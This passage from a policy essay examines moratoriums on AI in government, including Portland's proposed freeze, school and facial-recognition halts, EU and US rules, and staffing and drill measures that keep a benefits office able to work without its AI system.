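The expiry dates would give each office some notice, but a contract could still end before the office has a fallback. The council could deal with this by deciding on exemptions six months before each contract ends, and by asking every applicant what would happen to its decisions without the system.

Portland would exempt tools the city considers low-risk, such as software that sorts email or defends against hackers. Any such exemption gives bureaus a reason to describe their tools as low-risk, so the council would need someone outside the bureaus to check the descriptions. The office that would do this isn't running yet.

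### Objections in Portland

Opponents say the city already has the safeguards Dunphy wants. In a letter to the council, *Opposition to Proposed Chapter 34.20*, Owendoff (2026) cites BTS-4.04, an administrative rule that sets out eight principles, including privacy, equity and accountability. A review team with members from the technology, equity, auditor's and city attorney's offices has assessed proposed uses of AI since February 2026. A steering committee set up in December 2025 examines the riskiest and most visible ones. A city spokesperson told OPB that the city reviews every new AI tool, and reviews riskier products more strictly.

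Dunphy doubts that the city's bureaus follow these rules consistently, and he has some evidence. The city allowed most employees to use Microsoft Copilot, a generative AI assistant, from April 2026, but prohibited the police from using it. In October the newspaper Street Roots reported that the police were planning to use it anyway. According to Owendoff, police and technology staff had held at least eight meetings about it. These plans don't show that the police used Copilot, and staff may have hoped to get the prohibition lifted, but nobody seems to have told them to stop planning.

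This evidence weakens the claim that the existing rules are enough, but it also suggests that another prohibition might not work much better, because the same bureaus would have to obey it and the same officials would have to notice violations. A moratorium would help if the council also gave someone access to each bureau's contracts and software accounts.

Owendoff also lists work that a freeze could obstruct. One pilot helps staff check simple building plans in a city that is short of housing. Another system answers non-emergency calls to the emergency centre, where staff review every case before sending anyone out. The freeze would also cover upgrades and partnerships, including one planned with Portland State University, unless the council exempted each one. The letter gives no figures for time saved or calls answered, so it's hard to say how much residents would lose. The two systems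 already in use could continue until their contracts ended.

The next question in the letter is whether police investigating child exploitation and human trafficking would be exempt. Going by Dunphy's account of the abuse-image pilot, they could keep their existing system but would need an exemption to use it more widely. A council might well grant one. But if it exempted every use with a sympathetic purpose, the freeze would mostly stop routine office software and still allow systems whose use can lead to imprisonment.

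Owendoff would write BTS-4.04 into the city code, audit each bureau and give the city's data and privacy officer a vote on the steering committee instead of imposing a freeze. These are good suggestions, and the council could adopt them with or without a moratorium. The disagreement is mainly about whether bureaus should be able to add systems while the city makes these changes. Portland began work on policies for automated decision systems after a council resolution of February 2023, so neither a promise to strengthen the rules soon nor a one-year deadline is very reassuring.

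Strict, slow review can have nearly the same effect as a freeze, though a supplier with a safe product can still get it approved. Sanford (2026) reports in *Seattle mayor pumps the brakes on the city’s AI chatbot adoption* that in Seattle, where the mayor slowed the adoption of chatbots in March 2026, only one chatbot besides Copilot had completed the city's privacy and security review. That chatbot answers questions about mapping software for a limited number of staff.

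### A pause with no date

The pause in Portland's schools is already in force. The board approved it unanimously as an amendment to the 2026–27 budget. It covers existing and future contracts, and its main purpose is to stop the use of generative AI from expanding. The board also gave the district 120 days to produce an inventory of its generative AI, with the cost of each contract, the data shared with suppliers and recommendations for future use.

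Until the board adopts an AI policy, it must approve every contract related to generative AI in advance, including those under $150,000, which normally don't need its approval. Some members objected that a budget amendment was the wrong place to make policy, and the vice chair, Michelle DePass, warned that acting urgently could shut out people who should have a say. Supporters replied that work on the long-term policy would include those people.

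The pause ends when the board has a fuller system of oversight. That could take a long time, since Willamette Week notes that the board has sometimes taken years to develop a policy. The proposed city freeze would instead run until a fixed date, December 2027 according to Owendoff, and could end before the Data and Privacy Office is ready.

A moratorium can have both an end date and a condition for ending, but the way drafters combine them affects who has a reason to delay. Aurora, a city in Colorado, stopped reviewing applications for new data centres across much of its area until 30 September 2027 or until it adopts new rules, whichever comes first. This lets people who dislike the rules delay them until the date passes. If the halt lasted until whichever came later, people who liked the halt could prolong it by delaying the rules. A council could reduce both problems by setting a date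 and requiring a public vote and a report on the unfinished work before any extension.

### Facial recognition

Such halts have the longest history in police use of facial recognition. San Francisco banned the technology for all city departments, including the police, in May 2019, and other American cities soon did the same. Several states chose more temporary restrictions.

California barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras from January 2020 until 1 January 2023, and the legislature didn't extend the ban. From July 2021, Virginia's local police needed the legislature's express permission to use facial recognition. A law gave them that permission a year later, but required the software to meet an accuracy standard in federal tests. Vermont barred police use in 2020 until its legislature authorised it, and the next year made an exception for investigations of child sexual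 exploitation.

Virginia's halt had no end date, yet it was much shorter than California's. Whether a majority of legislators wanted the police to have the technology mattered more than an end date. Virginia's halt was still not a failure, because the state's police had no state rules on facial recognition before it and had some afterward. California's halt ended without a replacement law on body cameras, so the state gained little beyond three years without the technology.

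City bans can also be reversed. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after a rise in killings. Italy suspended the use of facial-recognition cameras in public places in December 2021 and later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. But the police, whose use most worries civil-liberties groups, could still use them with the data-protection authority's approval.

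Police have also found ways round the rules. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that they were not allowed to run themselves. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving automatic alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. If a moratorium forbids a department only to operate the software, an officer can lawfully ask another department to run the search. The drafters can also forbid the department to request or use anyone else's results, but someone would then have to detect informal requests between officers.

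A supplier's halt covers only its own products. In June 2020 Amazon stopped selling its facial-recognition service to the police for a year, and it later extended the halt indefinitely, but police forces could still buy from other companies. Portland went further than most cities by restricting private users. The city's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* bans them from using facial recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, on the grounds that it routinely misidentifies women and people of colour.

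The table compares four of these texts and proposals with Bachelet's call at the UN.

| Halt | What it covers | Systems already in use | Main exemptions | When it ends | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland City Council (proposed 2026) | New AI software, including free programs | Continue but can't expand; some can't be renewed | Tools the city considers low-risk | December 2027 | Council grants further exemptions |
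| Portland Public Schools (2026) | Generative AI | Covered, mainly to stop expansion | Contracts the board approves | When the board adopts a policy | School board |
| California (2020) | Facial recognition with police body cameras | Stopped | Editing footage before release | 1 January 2023 | Courts, if someone sues |
| Virginia (2021) | Facial recognition by local police | Stopped | State police | When the legislature authorises use | Legislature |
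| Bachelet's call (2021) | AI that seriously endangers human rights | Sale and use stop | Uses without such a risk | When adequate safeguards exist | Left to governments |

California's law is the only one of the five that relied on people outside government to enforce it. They can do so only if they know about a violation, and someone whom an officer has identified through a body camera may never find out.

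### A duty to consider a moratorium

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" or other measures on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

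This is a weak duty, because a government can decide that no current use is incompatible with human rights, or that a milder measure will deal with one that is. The convention also excludes national defence, and it gives governments more freedom over private companies than over public bodies and the firms that act for them. It enters into force only after ratification by five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and it binds only states that ratify it.

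Article 16(4) could still help people who want a halt. A parliament could ask its government which uses of AI it has assessed and what it concluded. If the government had never considered the fraud score used by its benefits agency, it would have to explain why.

### Halting models or buildings

Many of the moratoriums called for in 2026 would not stop any institution from using AI. In June the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 9–0 for *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It calls for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) until there is a guarantee that it aligns with human values and well-being. A city can't impose such a halt, and no developer could meet the condition if "guarantee" means certainty.

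People often use arguments for one kind of halt to support the other. Dunphy's statement quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who thinks pausing AI development would give democracies time to adapt and researchers time to work out how to make AI safe. Dunphy's own proposal would not directly affect development.

When an AI company pauses its own training or holds back a new model, its customers keep using the models they already have. The company can also end the pause whenever it likes, since no legislature set the terms. Such a pause might prevent a serious accident, but it doesn't make an office that has dismissed its caseworkers any less dependent on AI.

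The most common kind of halt is now on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Seattle's council voted 9–0 for a one-year halt, joining more than 70 American cities and counties with temporary or permanent bans, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Seattle passes moratorium on new data centers amid national backlash*. The council can extend the halt by six months. It covers only new data centres that draw more than about 20 megawatts, so the city's 30 existing ones are unaffected. Denver's one-year halt also exempts any site that already has a permit, including the one that provoked protests, according to Denverite's *Data center moratorium gets unanimous approval in Denver, but that's just the beginning* (2026).

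Residents support these halts for reasons including water, noise, electricity bills and dislike of AI. One Denver councillor said she would be happy if a ban slowed the growth of AI. A local halt probably does little to slow the use of AI, because a hospital in Denver can run its software on computers in another state.

Microsoft applied to build a large data centre in Aurora hours before a halt on new data centres took effect there, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*. An agency that expects a freeze on new AI has the same reason to sign contracts early. Dunphy presented his proposal to a committee on 29 October, almost five weeks before the council was due to discuss it. A council can remove the incentive by applying the freeze to contracts signed after the day of the announcement.

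### Why a general halt is harder

Seattle can enforce its halt on data centres fairly easily, because a developer needs a permit and nobody can hide a building that uses 20 megawatts. A general halt to AI in consequential decisions would have no such checkpoint, because suppliers add AI to software that offices already own, sometimes in a routine update, and staff can use chatbots that nobody has approved. An office could therefore break the rules without buying anything, and perhaps without its managers knowing.

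A general halt also requires officials to decide which of many AI uses it covers. If an official needed two working days to decide whether a use was consequential and whether it qualified for an exemption, the 3,600 uses in the American federal inventories would take 7,200 working days, or a year's work for about 33 people with scarce expertise. If the government rushed these decisions, it would have to rely on the agencies' own descriptions of their uses.

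Exemptions multiply for the same reason. A halt that covered hospitals, courts, banks and benefits offices would need to exempt endoscopy software, fraud checks on card payments and tools its drafters had not foreseen. Each exemption would need its own definition, and would give suppliers another category to try to fit their products into.

A narrow halt on automatic refusals of benefits is much easier to check. Every refusal produces a letter and a file, so an inspector can pick files at random and ask which caseworker made the decision and on what evidence. If an agency were illegally automating 5% of its refusals, a check of 60 files would have a 95% chance of including at least one automated refusal. The inspector would recognise it only if the law required the agency to record who decided and how long they spent on the file, since a clerk's name on the letter doesn't show that the clerk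 made the decision.

Under a general halt, the inspector would have no comparable set of files to sample. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to summarise a medical report, and then refuses the claim after reading only the summary, leaves a file that looks as if no AI was used. To prevent this, a legislature would have to monitor what staff do on their work computers and their own phones. That is a lot of surveillance to enforce a rule that the same staff might follow voluntarily if the agency gave them time to read the report.

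## Can institutions use AI and keep the ability to stop?

A government can let institutions use AI on conditions that keep it removable, instead of halting it in general. Each condition addresses a particular cause of dependence. For example, a contract that makes it easy to switch AI suppliers doesn't help an office that has dismissed the caseworkers who could do the work without AI.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes eight measures for the British public sector: impact assessments before deployment, expiry dates for approvals, authorisation of each use, regular audits, compulsory incident reporting, purchasing rules to prevent lock-in, open-source alternatives and an independent regulator. He offers them for a future AI bill and reports no trials of them, so evidence on whether they work has to come from similar rules elsewhere.

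### Approving one use at a time

An institution can avoid dependence most easily before it adopts a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo for American state governments, says that too many leaders plan how to use AI before deciding whether to use it. By 2024, 59% of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available.

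Mackenzie-Gray Scott sorts tasks by how much they vary and whether a mistake could violate someone's rights. He considers AI suitable for routine tasks where mistakes are harmless or easy to reverse, such as directing callers to the right department, but not for varied tasks with high stakes, which would include deciding whether to take a child into care. Routine decisions with high stakes, such as many benefit refusals, are the hardest to classify, because a system that is nearly always right makes its reviewers less watchful.

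His scheme doesn't consider how hard a system would be to remove. Software that sorts a benefits office's post might pass easily, since staff can correct a misfiled letter. But if the office has closed its post room, it can't process claims without the software.

Authorising each use separately limits a different cause of dependence, the spread of a tool from one task to the next. An office approved to draft letters with a language model needs new approval before caseworkers can use the same model to summarise medical reports. This takes up reviewers' time and delays useful applications. It also depends on staff asking first, and Portland's police reportedly planned to use an assistant that the city had forbidden them to use.

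An impact assessment requires an agency to examine a system's likely effects before using it. Under M-25-21, a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), American agencies must compare a high-impact system with their existing process, consider the effects of not using AI, and have a named official accept the risk. OMB also requires a reviewer who did not help develop the system, but that reviewer works for the same agency. The assessment does not have to include a plan for making the same decisions without the system. Such a plan would be the most useful addition for preventing dependence.

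Agencies may also write overly optimistic assessments. In discussions with risk and compliance practitioners, Caetano, Davis and colleagues found that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk when they have discretion (*De-Risking Automated Decisions*, 2022). An outside reviewer would have less reason to please the managers who want the system, though outside review costs more and takes longer.

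### Expiry dates and audits

A sunset clause ends approval for a system after a set period unless someone renews it. This counters inertia because officials have to justify keeping the system instead of justifying its removal. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants such clauses for public-sector systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The main drawbacks are repeated reviews and uncertainty for suppliers, who may charge more for a contract that could end early.

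Experience with other laws suggests that legislators often renew what they have come to rely on. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly, then made 14 permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020, so an expiry date can work, but in this case it took almost two decades. A regulator would find it even harder to refuse renewal to an office that can't decide claims without its software.

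Audits help institutions find faults that staff no longer notice. Caetano and colleagues explain that auditors in an ordinary company can ask employees why they made a decision, but an automated system may leave no record of its reasons. An auditor then has to test the system on cases with known answers, which requires access to the system and a good set of cases.

New York City's experience shows how an audit requirement can fail. Since July 2023, employers there have had to publish annual bias audits of certain hiring software. Researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring every employer to declare which hiring software it uses, including any it considers exempt.

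Compulsory incident reporting would let one agency learn from another's mistakes with the same product. It costs little, but it can't reveal errors that nobody notices, such as fraud in files that the benefits agency never opens.

### Interchangeable suppliers

An institution can reduce its dependence on one company by keeping another company's product ready. This measure has the best evidence from practice, since the State Department's chatbot already ran on several models when the government banned Claude. The institution has to pay to test and connect more than one product, and its staff may have to avoid features that only one supplier offers.

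OMB's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) directs American agencies to write contracts that protect them from being locked in to a supplier. These protections can include the right to move data and models elsewhere, rights to code produced under the contract, and help with transferring knowledge. Agencies must also be able to test the product regularly on data the supplier can't see. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should immediately work with the supplier to plan the transfer of its data.

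The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. It excludes national security systems, including the classified networks where Claude was hardest to replace, and common commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors. Its provision for retiring systems is also weak, because agencies have to set criteria only "where practicable".

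A July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in language models requires new contracts to charge the supplier for decommissioning if an agency ends the contract because the model breaches the order's principles. A broader version of this rule would give suppliers a reason to make their products easy to remove, though decommissioning costs would not normally include rehiring caseworkers.

European banks have a stricter duty under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 28 requires banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy technology services for critical or important functions to have exit strategies. These must let them leave a supplier without disrupting their business, breaching regulations or harming service to customers. Firms must also identify alternatives and document, test and review their exit plans. These rules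 cover an AI credit model if a bank buys it as a service for a critical function.

A bank can satisfy DORA's exit duty by moving to another AI supplier or running a model itself. It does not have to show that its loan officers could decide on loans without AI. The same limit applies to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposal for a state-controlled, open-source platform with replaceable parts. A department that could hire people to maintain such a platform could stop depending on one company, but it might still be unable to work without AI.

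### Legal duties to stop

OMB's memo M-25-21 gave American agencies a year, until April 2026, to meet minimum standards for high-impact AI, including testing, monitoring, staff training and appeals. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding eligibility for benefits or detecting fraud in government services. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

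The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground rewards dependence on AI, because an agency that dismissed its caseworkers could argue that compliance would interrupt payments, while one that kept them could comply or switch the system off. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. OMB could strengthen these rules by allowing waivers on the second ground only for agencies that commit to a date for restoring a fallback.

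Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An institution must also suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator if it has reason to believe that a system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

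Article 27 requires most public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. It also covers some decisions about credit, life insurance and health insurance. The assessment must include the institution's plan for what to do if the risks occur. None of these three articles requires the institution to show that it could keep making decisions after switching the system off.

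These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank therefore has a reason to install a credit model before December 2027 and then avoid significant improvements to its design.

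The Omnibus also makes the Article 27 assessment easier. According to the text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), institutions can reuse relevant parts of their data-protection assessments, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. If the office added a question about how the institution would decide without the AI system, many public bodies would have to consider their fallback before adopting the system.

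### A fallback test for a benefits office

Schmitz and Bryson defend AI in bureaucracies on the condition, among others, that an agency keeps its long-term capacity. They argue that the agency therefore needs enough employees to absorb crises and turnover while preserving its knowledge. They don't say how many, but an office can estimate the number.

Suppose the office that once employed 100 caseworkers receives 2,000 claims a week, and each caseworker can decide 20 a week. Of the 2,000, 600 come from people with no other income, who need a decision within a week. The other 1,400 can wait up to eight weeks, the legal deadline. The office wants to survive a ten-week failure of its AI system and assumes that the repaired system would clear any backlog immediately.

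The number of caseworkers it needs is

[U + N × (1 − W/T)] / s,

where U is the weekly number of urgent claims, N the number of other claims, W the weeks those can wait, T the length of the failure (at least W), and s the number of claims a caseworker decides each week. Here that is [600 + 1,400 × (1 − 8/10)] / 20, or 44.

Thirty of the 44 caseworkers decide the urgent claims. The other 14 decide 2,800 ordinary claims over the ten weeks, which covers all those that arrived in the first two weeks. The remaining 11,200 have waited no more than eight weeks when the system returns, so 11,200 is the largest backlog the office can tolerate. If everyone can work 10% faster in an emergency, 40 caseworkers are enough. The office kept only 20, who could not decide even all the urgent claims.

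The result depends heavily on how long the failure lasts. At the normal pace, a 20-week failure would require 72 caseworkers, and a halt of several years would eventually require all 100. A reserve of 40 mainly gives the office ten weeks to act. If hiring and training 60 more people takes nine months, a government that wants to withdraw the system would have to give about seven months' notice.

Neighbouring offices could share the cost of the 20 extra caseworkers, but if they all used the same AI system, they would all need those caseworkers at once when it was halted.

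The office also has to rehearse its fallback, because it can stop working without anyone noticing. For example, the paper forms might refer to a repealed rule, or nobody might have access to the old database. If a fault is equally likely to occur at any time, it goes undiscovered for six months on average with annual drills and about six weeks with quarterly drills.

A one-day drill would do little harm. The 40 caseworkers could decide 160 of the 400 claims that arrive that day, including all 120 urgent ones, and the other 240 would wait until the next day. One drill each year should last a full week, to show whether staff can sustain the emergency pace. They would decide 880 of that week's 2,000 claims, and the other 1,120 would be well within the legal deadline. Other caseworkers should check for mistakes by deciding a sample of the same claims again, because an office can clear a backlog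 by deciding carelessly.

Research on pilots suggests what the drills should include. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots' manual flying skills held up fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This was a small study of a different job, but it is a reason to rehearse contradictory evidence and unusual family circumstances as well as routine claims.

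Between drills, the reserve staff could decide a random selection of real claims without seeing the system's output. This would keep them in practice and show whether the system makes better decisions than people do.

### When safeguards erode

The main objection to all these measures is that the pressures that create dependence also weaken the safeguards. Each year that the AI system works, the 20 extra caseworkers look more like a waste of money. If there is a 10% chance in each annual budget that managers will cut them, there is a 65% chance they will be gone within ten years. Drills are also easy to postpone when the office is busy.

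The Digital Omnibus gives this objection some support. European legislators postponed the main duties on high-risk AI before they took effect, partly because compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. They also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI well enough with a weaker duty to support their learning. But the technical standards for the high-risk duties were late, which is a reasonable ground for delay. The same law also added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers.

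An office can make its reserve staff harder to cut by giving them useful work, such as the random selection of claims. Schmitz and Bryson also point out that a bureaucracy's slowness to change can protect the public from sudden shifts in policy. A legislature could use that slowness by writing a minimum number of caseworkers into law, so that managers can't reduce it in a single budget.

Someone outside the office should also run the drills and publish the results. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposed regulator, independent of government and accountable to Parliament, could do this. It would need its own experienced caseworkers. It would also need secure funding, because a government could otherwise cut its budget to avoid embarrassing results.

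The penalty for failing a drill has to be one the regulator would impose. If the only penalty were switching the system off, the regulator would probably grant a waiver, because a shutdown would hurt claimants. The regulator could instead forbid further staff cuts and give the office nine months to return 10% of its claims to caseworkers. That would be 200 claims a week, which ten more caseworkers could decide. The office could afford this, and each failed drill would make it less dependent on the system.

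These safeguards would still depend on politicians continuing to pay for them. The office should therefore hold the first drill before it dismisses anyone. Forty caseworkers could try to run the office for a week while the other 60 worked elsewhere in the building. If the 40 couldn't cope, the 60 could return to their desks the following Monday.
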